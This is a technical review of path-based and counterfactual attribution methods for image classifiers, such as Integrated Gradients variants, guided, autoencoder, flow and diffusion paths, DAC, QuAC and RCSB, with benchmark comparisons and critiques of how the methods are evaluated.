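Barkan and colleagues report that BEE outperformed 13 other methods on eight measures. But BEE chooses its final map using the same measure later used to evaluate it. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten maps that differ only by random variation would raise the score without improving the explanation. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of attempts, or select maps with one measure and evaluate them with another.

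*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2025) uses the classifier to define missing information. Its method, UNI, perturbs the image in a direction that corresponds to making the network unlearn the class, and uses the result as the baseline. The user therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether black, blur or noise represents missing information. However, UNI has the same problem as IG² and SIGMA, because a small perturbation may remove the class from the network's output without removing the object from the image.

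### Fixed paths as a comparison

To see what adapting to the classifier adds, one can compare these methods with better paths that ignore it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that reveals the photograph from coarse to fine. They take the difference between input and baseline and split it into simple patterns with the singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. The patterns that account for most of the difference usually show large shapes, and the smallest ones usually show texture and noise. The path fades in the large patterns first:

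γ(t) = b + Σₖ φₖ(t) × patternₖ

Each weight φₖ rises from 0 to 1, starting later for smaller patterns. If all the weights rise together, the path is a straight line, as in Integrated Gradients. Spectral Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, and it also satisfies linearity because its path depends only on the two end images. It takes about 16% longer to run than Integrated Gradients.

Kim and colleagues measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on ImageNet, where higher is better. Their comparison included Blur IG, an older method whose fixed path gradually sharpens a blurred copy:

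| Method | Path depends on the classifier? | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided path | Yes | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| IG² | Yes | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| SAMP | Yes | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| Blur IG | No | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral path | No | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Both coarse-to-fine paths beat all three adaptive methods, which in turn beat the straight line. The adaptive methods were also less reliable on other data. For photographs of flowers, IG² fell well below Integrated Gradients on every network, for example 0.019 against 0.177 on ResNet18. The methods use different baselines, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the path, but it does show that a large improvement over the straight line is possible without consulting the classifier. Kim and colleagues caution that their path is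 optimal only for reconstructing the image, which doesn't make the resulting map faithful.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) presents a second fixed design, Reveal-IG. Its path consists of probability distributions instead of single images. At the start, every pixel is random noise around an average value. The centre of the noise then moves towards the photograph while its spread shrinks to a quarter of what it was. At each stage, the method averages the logit over ten noisy images and calculates how this average responds to changes in each pixel's centre and spread. Adding up both effects gives the pixel's attribution.

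Because some noise remains at the end, completeness holds only for the average logit: the attributions add up to the change in the logit averaged over noisy copies, not exactly to the logit of the clean photograph. With 50 stages, one map requires 500 samples and takes about seven times as long as Integrated Gradients.

Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by positive attribution on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and again subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, the guided path 0.104 and Integrated Gradients 0.076. When they ranked pixels by the size of the attribution regardless of sign, Reveal-IG fell to 0.196, while the guided path rose to 0.133 and Integrated Gradients to 0.080. Blur IG was marginally ahead of all three at 0.199. Reveal-IG's main advantage thus seems to be that it separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

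Measurements along the path show that Integrated Gradients and the guided path both assign most of their attribution early, while the image is still far from the photograph, whereas Reveal-IG assigns most of it late. The guided path avoids steep gradients, but images near the baseline still dominate its attribution map.

### The circularity objection

The guided path's rule raises a more basic concern than its scores do. The map should explain how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel. If that sensitivity also determines the path, the speckle may fade because the path avoids the behaviour the map is meant to explain.

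Suppose x₁ shows an insect and x₂ a photographer's watermark, and the score for "bee" is F = (x₁ + x₁x₂) / 2. The insect alone gives 0.5, the watermark alone gives 0, and both together give 1. The classifier has learned a shortcut, since the watermark doubles the score whenever an insect is visible. From a black baseline, the straight line attributes 0.75 to the insect and 0.25 to the watermark. The guided path moves the watermark first, because its gradient is 0 while the insect is absent, and then moves the insect, which gets the entire attribution of 1. The resulting map is clean and satisfies completeness, but it attributes nothing to the watermark, even though removing the watermark would halve the score.

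Forcing the path through one anchor halfway along the straight line restores an attribution of 0.125 to the watermark. A result on retinal photographs suggests that something similar can happen in practice. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared attribution maps for a network that detects diabetic eye disease with human annotations. Integrated Gradients scored 0.833. The guided path without anchors scored 0.619, below even a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network (0.643). With 20 anchors, the guided path scored 0.863. The comparison covers only 165 images and measures agreement with people, so it doesn't prove that the unanchored path missed what the network used. Still, the method scored highest (0.865) with 40 anchors, when it had the least freedom to avoid steep regions.

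One reply is that steep gradients on the straight line often have little to do with the photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that images very close to the line can have extremely high or low scores, which make the gradients on the line large even though the path never passes through those images. Avoiding these steep regions would then remove an artefact. This is plausible for much of the speckle, but a pixel with a small gradient may be irrelevant or may matter only in combination with others, like the pixels in the watermark.

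Salek and Enguehard offer a broader defence, arguing that an attribution method should explain the classifier as it is, including its biases. They argue that a path shaped by the classifier can make those biases more visible, while one restricted to realistic images might hide them. They are right that depending on the classifier isn't a fault in itself, since every attribution does. But they didn't test a classifier with a known bias, so their experiments don't show that a path avoiding steep regions would reveal one.

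IG² and SIGMA carry the opposite risk. Because they follow directions in which the network's activations or class probability change quickly, they are less likely to miss a sensitivity but more likely to find one that played no part in the original decision, as with SIGMA's misclassified goldfish.

One can check the guided path with little extra computation by also computing the straight-line map and looking for regions that lose most of their credit on the guided path. One can then replace those regions in the photograph and run the classifier again. In the watermark example, a single run would show the score falling from 1 to 0.5.

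## Paths supplied by image-generating models

Coarse-to-fine paths follow the same formula for every photograph. An image-generating model has learned from many pictures how pixels vary together, so it can supply a path suited to the particular photograph. Researchers use these paths hoping to evaluate the classifier's gradients on more realistic images.

### Why a straight line leaves the realistic images

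The early images on a straight-line path are almost entirely black or almost entirely noise, depending on which baseline is used. Few of a classifier's training images look like these, so training hardly constrains its response to them. These early images matter because Integrated Gradients assigns most of its attribution early on the path, as Murphy and Shrestha found.

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. A common idealisation treats the realistic images as a thin curved surface, or *manifold*, in the space of all possible images. If pictures had only two pixels and the realistic ones were those with x₁² + x₂² = 1, the realistic pictures would form a circle. With (1, 0) as the baseline and (0, 1) as the input, the straight line between them cuts across the inside of the circle and reaches (0.5, 0.5) halfway. A generator that has learned the circle can instead follow it through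 (0.71, 0.71). For the class score x₁ × x₂, which is 0 at both ends, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are −0.5 and 0.5 along the straight line, and −0.79 and 0.79 along the arc.

The guided path, which changes a few pixels at a time, also leaves the circle. If x₁ alone rises by 0.1 from (0.71, 0.71), the new picture is 0.073 away from the circle, whereas a step of the same length along the tangent ends only 0.005 away. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. The error from changing selected pixels usually shrinks in proportion to the step, while the error of a tangent step shrinks with the square of the step. Smaller steps therefore don't solve the guided path's problem, because the path then needs more of them.

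A path made entirely of realistic images avoids the classifier's behaviour far from such images, but its attributions still depend on the behaviour right next to them. This is because a pixel's gradient describes the effect of changing that pixel alone, which usually makes an image unrealistic. For example, the class scores x₂ and x₂ + (x₁² + x₂² − 1) agree on every realistic image, because the part in brackets is 0 on the circle. Yet the first score gives attributions of 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, while the second gives −1 and 2. Both scores are additive, so no choice of path can change these attributions.

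### Guided paths inside an autoencoder

Kim and colleagues' method, MA-GIG, applies the rule of the guided path inside an *autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, its *latent code*, and the decoder draws a picture from a code. MA-GIG encodes the baseline and the photograph. Starting from the baseline's code, it then

1. decodes the current code into a picture,
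2. calculates how the class probability responds to each number in the code,
3. selects the numbers with the smallest absolute gradients (5% to 20% of them in the experiments),
4. moves only those numbers towards their values in the photograph's code, and
5. repeats these steps a fixed number of times before setting the whole code to that of the photograph.

MA-GIG uses the decoded pictures as its integration path, replacing the first and last with the original baseline and photograph. For each pixel, it then sums the gradient times the change in pixel value at each step, as any path method does. Changing one number in the latent code changes many pixels together, in a way the decoder learned from real pictures.

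Kim and colleagues can guarantee a realistic path only for a perfect autoencoder, one that reproduces every realistic image exactly, produces a realistic image from every code, and changes the picture whenever the code changes slightly. No real autoencoder does all this, and a black baseline isn't a typical photograph. Whether real decoders come close enough to help is an empirical question.

The experiments covered three datasets and three classifiers. They included two older methods that use an autoencoder but ignore the classifier when choosing the path. Enhanced IG takes the straight line between the two codes, and Manifold IG takes a shortest curved path. These are the ImageNet results for the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better:

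| Method | Path through an autoencoder? | Avoids steep gradients? | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | No | No | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Enhanced IG | Yes | No | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.194 |
| Manifold IG | Yes | No | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.160 |
| Guided path | No | Yes | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.277 |
| MA-GIG | Yes | Yes | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.328 |

An autoencoder path alone did not help. Enhanced IG scored below Integrated Gradients in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and Manifold IG did so in eight. MA-GIG, however, beat the ordinary guided path in all nine. The autoencoder seems to help mainly by keeping a path from straying as it follows small gradients.

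MA-GIG had the best difference score of the eight methods in eight of the nine combinations, but the best deletion score in only four. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its insertion score on ImageNet is lower than those of Grad-CAM and two methods that optimise masks directly.

To check that the path stays plausible, the researchers measured the perceptual distance between each intermediate image and the photograph, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. The distance was smaller for MA-GIG than for the guided path at every step. This is weak evidence of realism, because a path that moves quickly towards the photograph also stays close to it, even if the intermediate images look unrealistic.

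Kim and colleagues tested four autoencoders on ImageNet with ResNet18. The one from the image generator Kandinsky 2.1 reproduced pictures most accurately but gave the worst difference score, 0.233, while the other three scored between 0.254 and 0.264. An autoencoder trained only on ImageNet did about as well as one trained on a far larger collection. They conclude that the autoencoder's training pictures should resemble the pictures being explained. That could be a problem for medical scans, because a general-purpose decoder may produce implausible intermediate images for them.

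The circularity objection also applies to MA-GIG. If a few numbers in the code control a watermark and have small gradients while the insect is absent, the watermark will still appear first and get little attribution.

### Transport flows

Zhang and colleagues avoid that objection by deriving the path from the generator alone, without using the classifier. Their generator is a *flow*, which gradually turns random noise into an image. It uses a *velocity field*, a network that takes an image and a time between 0 and 1 and returns the rate at which each pixel should change.

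To train the field v, one draws a noise image z₀, a training photograph z₁ and a random time t, and minimises

‖v((1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

The network receives a blend of noise and photograph and predicts the direction from one to the other. Many different pairs can produce nearly the same blend, but the network can return only one direction for it. It therefore learns the average of their directions, and the resulting paths curve even though a straight line connects each training pair.

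A second round of training, called Reflow, makes the paths straighter. It runs the first flow on fresh noise images, records the picture each one becomes, and trains a new field on these pairs. The lines joining each noise image to its picture now cross less often, so the new field has fewer conflicting directions to average.

To explain a photograph, the algorithm

1. runs the field backwards from the photograph to a noise image,
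2. runs it forwards again and stores the intermediate images (50 steps by default),
3. replaces the final image with the original photograph, which corrects a small numerical error, and
4. multiplies the gradient of the logit at each stored image by the change to the next image, and adds up the results.

Each photograph has its own noise image, which serves as the baseline, so the early images on the path are mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the path's images are typical of the transition from noise to photographs, not that they stay on a manifold of realistic images. A classifier trained on clean photographs has seen few such intermediate images, so the original argument for using a generator applies less well to flows than to autoencoders.

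The paths are also nearly straight. On average, they were 2.3% longer than the straight line between the same two images on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% longer on CelebA-HQ, a collection of portraits. A path 2.3% longer than the line is never farther from it than about 11% of the distance between its endpoints.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

The theorem behind this method concerns the formula for a fixed path γ. Write hᵢ(t) for the rate at which pixel i contributes to the class score:

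hᵢ(t) = ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t)

The path must be smooth and never stand still. Zhang and colleagues require an attribution rule to satisfy these axioms:

1. The attributions add up to the difference in class score (completeness).
2. The attributions for a weighted sum of two class scores are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
3. A pixel whose rate is zero throughout gets zero.
4. The speed at which one travels along the path makes no difference.
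5. A pixel's attribution depends on the class score only through that pixel's own rate, and changes continuously with it.

The theorem also assumes *separability*. For any rate that pixel i can have on this path, some class score must give pixel i exactly that rate and every other pixel a rate of zero. Under these assumptions, the path integral of the gradient is the only possible rule.

The proof starts with a class score of the kind that separability provides. By the third axiom, every pixel except i gets zero attribution, so by completeness pixel i gets the whole difference in score, which is the integral of hᵢ. By the fifth axiom, pixel i must get the same attribution under any other class score that gives it the same rate.

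The proof relies mainly on the fifth axiom and never uses the second or the fourth. A rule that pooled credit among neighbouring pixels, for example to treat a bee's wing as one object, would violate the fifth axiom. Zhang and colleagues reasonably defend the axiom as part of what it means to attribute a score pixel by pixel, but someone who rejects that aim has no reason to accept the theorem. Separability can also fail if the path crosses itself, because the class score has the same gradient each time the path passes through the same image.

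A further theorem deals with the choice of path. Zhang and colleagues select the flow with the lowest *kinetic action*, the average squared speed at which images change on the way from noise to photographs. Finding this flow is a form of *optimal transport*, the problem of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. If there is exactly one such flow and it is smooth enough, the whole method is unique. But the theorem covers only methods that minimise kinetic action, so it can't show that minimising it produces a good explanation. The researchers acknowledge this and present least action as one defensible principle among several. In practice they use a trained flow, which only approximates the optimal one.

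### Stability and numerical error

Independently trained flows can give different maps for the same photograph and classifier. Zhang and colleagues compared flows trained with three random seeds before and after the second training round. The average similarity between maps, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.716 to 0.911, and the rank correlation between the pixel orders rose from 0.662 to 0.882. Kinetic action fell by only about 5%.

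This is a large gain in stability, although a stable map can still be wrong. The generator introduced the instability, since Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has no random seed and returns the same map every time. The experiment does not show that straighter paths caused the gain, because the second round also changes the noise image that the flow recovers from each photograph.

The researchers also prove that the error in the attributions is at most a constant times the error in the velocity field. This constant grows exponentially with how sharply the field varies between nearby images, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. In their checkpoint experiments, however, the two errors rose and fell together, with a median correlation above 0.95. They measured both errors against a fully trained flow because the ideal flow is unknown.

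The completeness error is easier to control. In the earlier test on bird photographs, it roughly halved when the number of steps doubled, as expected when each step uses the gradient at its starting image. Using the gradient at each step's midpoint would reduce the error faster if the class score is smooth.

On the image benchmarks, the flow was competitive with an ordinary diffusion model but not clearly better. With a black fill, its logit-based deletion score on CIFAR-10 was 0.456, compared with 0.444 for the diffusion path and 0.670 for Integrated Gradients. On CelebA-HQ, the scores were 0.184, 0.175 and 0.188, respectively. These benchmarks used flows from the first training round, so they don't show whether the more stable second-round maps are also more faithful.

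### Diffusion paths

A *diffusion model* generates pictures by removing noise in small steps. *Denoising Diffusion Path* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the integration path with one. Its method, DDPath, samples images centred on the photograph, with less and less noise. The paper reports clearer maps and better scores than earlier path methods, and states that DDPath satisfies essential axioms and can be combined with Integrated Gradients.

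Kavak and Wachinger dispute the claim about the axioms. In their reading of the published algorithm, the last image need not equal the photograph. The algorithm also averages the gradients without multiplying them by the change between images. For the one-pixel class score F = x, with baseline 0 and input 0.5, it returns 1, although completeness requires 0.5. If the algorithm works as printed, DDPath resembles an older technique that averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph. Its maps may still be useful in that case, but completeness is not a reason to trust them. There is no official code to confirm whether the printed version produced the reported results.

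*Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) introduces DiffIG, which trains a diffusion model to generate whole paths inside an autoencoder. Two further networks steer it towards paths with desired properties. One learns to predict the gap between the insertion and deletion scores, which is nearly the same quantity the researchers use to evaluate the maps. A high result is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness, as it is for masks that optimise the insertion score.

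The steering seems to contribute little. Kavak and Wachinger point out that in DiffIG's own experiments, the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering turned off. On pictures of pets with the classifier VGG16, for example, the score fell from 0.639 to 0.633. Averaging over more paths helped much more, and the average did much better than the single path that the steering network rated highest. This suggests that most of DiffIG's gain comes from averaging many varied paths.

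### Separating the baseline from the bend

Transport flows and similar methods change two things at once. They replace the black baseline with a noise image, and they bend the path. Kavak and Wachinger separate these changes by writing any path from a baseline b to an input x as

γ(t) = (1 − t)b + t x + ξ(t), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0

The first two terms are the straight line, and ξ is the deviation from it. The choice of baseline also has two parts, the pool of possible baseline images and the rule that pairs one with each photograph. A method that recovers a separate noise image from every photograph changes both the pool and the rule.

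The formula also explains why exact optimal transport produces straight lines. The velocity along the path is (x − b) + ξ′(t), so its average squared length is

∫₀¹ ‖γ′(t)‖² dt = ‖x − b‖² + ∫₀¹ ‖ξ′(t)‖² dt

The cross term disappears because ξ starts and ends at 0. Any deviation therefore adds to the kinetic action, so the path of least action between two images is the straight line at constant speed. When optimal transport minimizes squared distance, it only has to decide which noise image belongs to which photograph. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that, in the ideal case, their method is Integrated Gradients starting from a specially chosen noise image. The bends in a trained flow are errors relative to that ideal.

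Lowering a path's action doesn't necessarily change the explanation. Moving along the straight line with position t² instead of t raises the action by a third, but the path passes through the same images and gives the same attributions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the bend themselves on a subset of CIFAR-10. They compared the flow's path with a straight line between the same two images:

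| Path | Deletion, black fill | Deletion, blur fill | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the usual baseline | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Flow path | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
| Straight line from the flow's noise image | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

They describe the last two as comparable in faithfulness. The straight line was slightly better on deletion and the flow slightly better on insertion, so nearly all the improvement over the usual baseline came from the noise image.

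### Four controlled comparisons

Kavak and Wachinger carried out a much larger test on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers, all of which the classifiers (ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) had labelled correctly. They compared 15 attribution methods on nine measures. Five measures test faithfulness, including the insertion and deletion scores. Three test whether the map covers the object, and one tests whether the map changes when one explains a different class.

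They used two generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI, whose paths curve more. Neither is Zhang and colleagues' own flow. For each generator they

1. replaced the generated path with a straight line between the same two images,
2. kept the lines straight but shuffled the noise images among the photographs, and
3. discarded the generator and drew a random noise image for each photograph.

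This gave 48 comparisons per generator for each change, since the flower pictures had no object outlines. The table counts how often the altered version was significantly better, how often the researchers detected no difference, and how often it was significantly worse:

| Comparison | Flow model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against generated path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
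| Shuffled noise against the photograph's own | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Random noise, straight line against generated path | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The straightened path clearly did better than the diffusion path. Some of the improvement may be numerical, since a strongly curved path needs more steps for the same accuracy and both paths had about 100.

The result for the flow model is mixed. All ten of the straight line's wins were on object coverage or sensitivity to the class. On the five faithfulness measures, the straight line won none of the 30 comparisons and lost 11, and the other 19 showed no detectable difference. Six of the losses were on one measure, the rank correlation between attributions and changes in the prediction, and the average deletion scores were almost equal (0.137 for the line and 0.136 for the flow). The bend in the flow's path may have made the maps slightly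 more faithful. Kavak and Wachinger are right that the flow gives no consistent gain, but their claim to have debunked the benefit of generative paths goes further than these figures support.

The evidence against pairing is stronger. Shuffling the noise images improved the deletion score in all 12 settings, possibly because noise recovered from a photograph keeps faint traces of the photograph and so is a poorer stand-in for missing information. An exactly optimal pairing might still help, but neither generator provides one, so these results don't test it.

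### Averaging over baselines or over paths

The fourth comparison tested two ways to use additional computation without a generator. The first, which Kavak and Wachinger call *Expected Gaussian IG*, draws 16 random noise baselines and averages the maps from 16 straight paths, one per baseline. The second keeps one noise baseline and averages the maps from 16 random paths, on which different pixels change at different times. Expected Gaussian IG did better in 40 of the 48 comparisons and worse in one, with no detectable difference in the other seven. It also ranked first among all 15 methods on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

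The noise values follow a normal distribution, clipped at black and at full brightness. This largely solves the blackbird problem. A black pixel's colour value gets no credit when the noise is also black there, but this happens in only about one draw in six. Completeness still holds, with the average logit of the 16 noise images in place of a single baseline's logit.

These are the scores averaged over the datasets and classifiers, based on probabilities, with removed pixels replaced by the dataset's average colour:

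| Path | Gradients per map (approx.) | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from black | 100 | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Diffusion path | 100 | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Flow path | 100 | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Straight line from one random noise image | 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 9 random paths from one noise image | 100 | 0.114 | 0.398 |
| 16 random paths from one noise image | 1,600 | 0.099 | 0.417 |
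| Straight lines from 16 random noise images | 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The average over 16 baselines did better than the two generative paths (0.090 against 0.136 and 0.156), but it used about 16 times as many gradients. With roughly the same number of gradients as the generative paths, the single straight line from random noise still did slightly better than both. It also didn't require running the generator, which for the flow model took 200 passes per photograph.

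Kavak and Wachinger conclude that path design is overrated, but their results also show a benefit from averaging over paths. With about 100 gradients, nine coarse random paths had better deletion and insertion scores than one finely divided straight line from noise. With 1,600 gradients, averaging over paths improved deletion about three-quarters as much as averaging over baselines did. It barely improved another faithfulness measure, which is based on how well the attributions of random groups of pixels predict the effect of replacing them. On that measure, the single line scored 0.074, the 16 random paths 0.078 and the 16 baselines 0.207. The criticism therefore applies better to learned path shapes than to varied paths in general.

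### Autoencoder paths remain untested

The study covers only generators that work directly on pixels. Kavak and Wachinger state that they did not test MA-GIG or Manifold IG, whose paths run through an autoencoder. They examined DDPath and DiffIG in theory but ran no experiments on them.

MA-GIG starts from an ordinary baseline image, so a switch to noise baselines can't explain its lead over the guided path. That lead is better evidence for a learned path than any result from the pixel-based generators. But Kim and colleagues did not compare MA-GIG with an average over random noise baselines, which needs no autoencoder and is much simpler to run. Using the same noise baselines for both methods would show how much the autoencoder adds.

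## Paths that end in another class

A counterfactual path needs an end image, such as the fly that a bee turns into. One way to find it is to search for an image x′ that is close to the photograph x but has a high probability of "fly":

L(x′) = distance(x, x′) − λ × F_fly(x′)

If the search for a path to another class can change every pixel freely, it is nearly the same problem as an adversarial attack, and it tends to return the original image with faint noise added. Most methods therefore use an image generator to make the change. The generator keeps the image plausible, but it may also make changes that the classifier ignores, and comparing the two images isn't enough to identify them.

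### From two images to one mask

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, generate the second image first and then look for the differences that the classifier used. Their method, DAC, has six steps:

1. Train a cycle-GAN for each pair of classes. This is a pair of generators that learn to translate images from one class to the other and back, without needing matched examples.
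2. Translate the photograph, and keep the result only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8.
3. Compute an attribution map for the difference between the two images.
4. Apply a threshold to turn the map into a mask, then close small gaps and soften the edges.
5. Copy the masked region of the real image into the generated one and run the classifier on this hybrid.
6. Repeat with other thresholds, and choose the mask that best balances a small area against a large change in probability.

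For the third step, the researchers adapt existing attribution methods. In Integrated Gradients, the generated image c takes the place of the usual baseline:

D-IGᵢ = (cᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_new/∂xᵢ (x + t(c − x)) dt

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the rise in the new class's probability. A pixel that the generator did not change gets zero attribution. With a black baseline this was the blackbird problem, but here it is reasonable, because an unchanged pixel can't have caused the change in class. The path is a straight cross-fade, and the cycle-GAN learned only its endpoint.

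In the fifth step, the generated image is the one being edited, so a mask value of 1 replaces a generated pixel with the real one. The sixth step minimises

size(m) − [F_old(hybrid) − F_old(c)]

If we measure size as a share of the image, a mask that covers 5% and restores 0.70 of the old class's probability scores −0.65, which beats a mask that covers 30% and restores 0.85 (−0.55). The formula gives area and probability equal weight, which is as arbitrary as the weights in a single-mask loss. It also doesn't require the class to flip, so a 2% mask that restores 0.45 would beat a 40% mask that restores 0.80, even if the first hybrid still has the new label. Eckstein and colleagues show the change in probability beside each mask, and a viewer needs to check it.

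### Digits, shapes and synapses

The researchers compared attribution methods by plotting the restored probability against the size of the mask and taking the area under the curve, so a higher score is better. They used the MNIST digits and three other datasets. Synapses contains electron microscope images from the fruit fly brain, each labelled with one of six neurotransmitters, the chemicals that neurons release to signal to each other. A network can recognise the neurotransmitter from the image, but human experts can't. The researchers drew the images in the other two datasets themselves. In Disc-A the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in Disc-B it depends on which of three shapes is missing.

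| Dataset | Random map | Integrated Gradients, usual baseline | Integrated Gradients, generated baseline | Raw difference between the images | Best discriminative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Synapses | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Disc-A | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Disc-B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

On Disc-B, ordinary Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. It can only distribute credit over the input image, but the class depends on a shape missing from that image. The generated image contains the shape, so comparing the two images can show it.

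The raw difference uses no gradients, yet it matched the best method on MNIST and came close on the drawn shapes. On these datasets, attribution added little to the gain from having the second image. It added much more on Synapses, where the generator's changes were presumably more scattered. The ordinary methods were also at a disadvantage because they explained the real image without access to the generated one. They could highlight regions that the generator hadn't changed, and copying such a region from one image to the other has no effect.

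The method needs one cycle-GAN per pair of classes, which means 15 for the six neurotransmitters and almost 500,000 for ImageNet. It also works only for classes that look fairly similar. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that anyone could usefully translate a mouse into a tree. Because they discard failed translations, their results cover only the images that the generator translated successfully.

### Changes that the classifier ignores

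A generator learns how two classes differ in photographs, which may not be how a classifier tells them apart. If the bees in its training pictures usually sit on flowers and the flies on walls, it may change the flower into a wall when it turns the bee into a fly. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the background matters to the classifier, even if the classifier uses only the insect. Funke Lab's *So you’ve decided to use QuAC…* gives an example from microscopy in which the generator needlessly altered a membrane.

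The swap test deals with this by trying the changes separately. Suppose the probability of "bee" is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the generated fly. If copying the real flower into the generated image leaves the probability at 0.1, while copying the real insect raises it to 0.9, then the change of background didn't contribute to the flip, which couldn't be determined by looking at the two images.

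However, the test only separates changes in different places. If the generator makes the abdomen both darker and less striped, every mask over the abdomen copies both changes. The test also cannot identify a feature the generator never altered. Generators of this type often reproduce only part of the variety in their training pictures, so a feature the classifier uses may be missing from every pair.

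A copied region may also contain a pattern too faint to see. Eckstein and colleagues train the cycle-GAN independently of the classifier, which makes this less likely, but keeping only images that score at least 0.8 favours any that happen to contain such a pattern. A successful swap therefore proves that something in the region changes the class, but it may not be what a viewer notices there.

### QuAC and the Kenyon cells

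Adjavon and colleagues at the same laboratory introduced a later method, QuAC (Quantitative Attributions with Counterfactuals), in 2024. It uses a StarGAN, a single generator that translates between all the classes, so the number of networks no longer grows with the number of class pairs. According to Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?*, the method tries 100 thresholds for each attribution map to find the smallest mask with the largest effect.

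QuAC also reverses the swap by copying the generated region into the real image, so the final picture is real everywhere outside the mask and easier to compare with the original. But the reversal changes what the mask must do, much as the preservation and deletion games did. Suppose a classifier predicts "bee" if either the abdomen or the wings look like a bee's. Copying the real abdomen into the generated fly restores "bee", so DAC's mask could cover only the abdomen. Copying the generated abdomen into the real photograph leaves the prediction at "bee" because the real wings are still present, so QuAC would need a mask that covers both.

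The laboratory applied QuAC to the synapse classifier, which was accurate at a task that people can't do. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* gives two reasons for examining the classifier's features: to check that it didn't rely on confounders, and to discover unknown differences between synapses. Candidate features included the length of the synaptic cleft (the gap between the two neurons) and the size of the vesicles that hold the neurotransmitter.

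The classifier also systematically mislabelled the synapses of Kenyon cells, neurons involved in the fly's sense of smell, as releasing dopamine, although they release acetylcholine. The researchers used QuAC to turn images of these synapses into ones that the classifier labelled "acetylcholine", and annotated the changes in 100 high-scoring examples. Three of the common changes matched differences they had already found between correctly labelled dopamine and acetylcholine synapses. Funke Lab concludes that Kenyon cell synapses look more like the dopamine synapses in the training data.

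This conclusion can be tested without the generator or the classifier. In flies, a longer cleft is associated with more receiving neurons, which can be counted in a complete wiring diagram of the fly brain. If Kenyon cells differ from other acetylcholine neurons in this count as the images suggest, the classifier has found a real feature of the cells. If they don't, the visible change in the cleft may have come from the generator.

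### Choosing the region beforehand

DAC and QuAC let the generator change the whole image and work out afterwards which changes affected the class. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) instead choose where the image may change before generating anything. As an example of an unrestricted edit, they show a photograph of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul, another bird. The edit altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so it was impossible to tell from the result which alteration had changed the class.

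RCSB regenerates part of an image to change its class. The user supplies a mask that is 1 where the image may change. A generator trained to repair damaged images fills in that region, while the classifier's gradients steer it towards the new class. The repair starts from the damaged image instead of pure noise, so the classifier can use the intact surroundings from the first step.

The classifier's gradients are unreliable while the region is noisy, so RCSB predicts the finished picture at each step and computes the gradient on that prediction. It also smooths the gradients over successive steps, rescales them, and starts from a partly noised copy of the original region instead of an empty one. The researchers measured realism with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares a standard network's activations on two sets of images; a lower value means the sets are more alike. On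 about 2,000 images, using the predicted picture lowered the FID from 46.4 to 27.5, and all four changes together lowered it to 16.1.

The region can come from an Integrated Gradients map or from a program that outlines whatever object the user names, or the user can draw it by hand. With hand-drawn regions, changing either a cat's paws or its snout was enough to make the classifier label the image "tiger". In a picture of two cucumbers, changing one of them was enough to make the label "zucchini".

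When an edit is confined to a fixed region, everything outside it is unchanged, so the change inside must have caused the new label. But the region may not have mattered to the original label. Sobieski and colleagues also paired photographs with random irregular masks covering 10–20% of the image, and the edits still flipped the class in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. The researchers take this as a sign of the method's versatility, but it is also a reason for caution, because a generator that can paint whatever the classifier responds to can change the label from almost anywhere in the picture.

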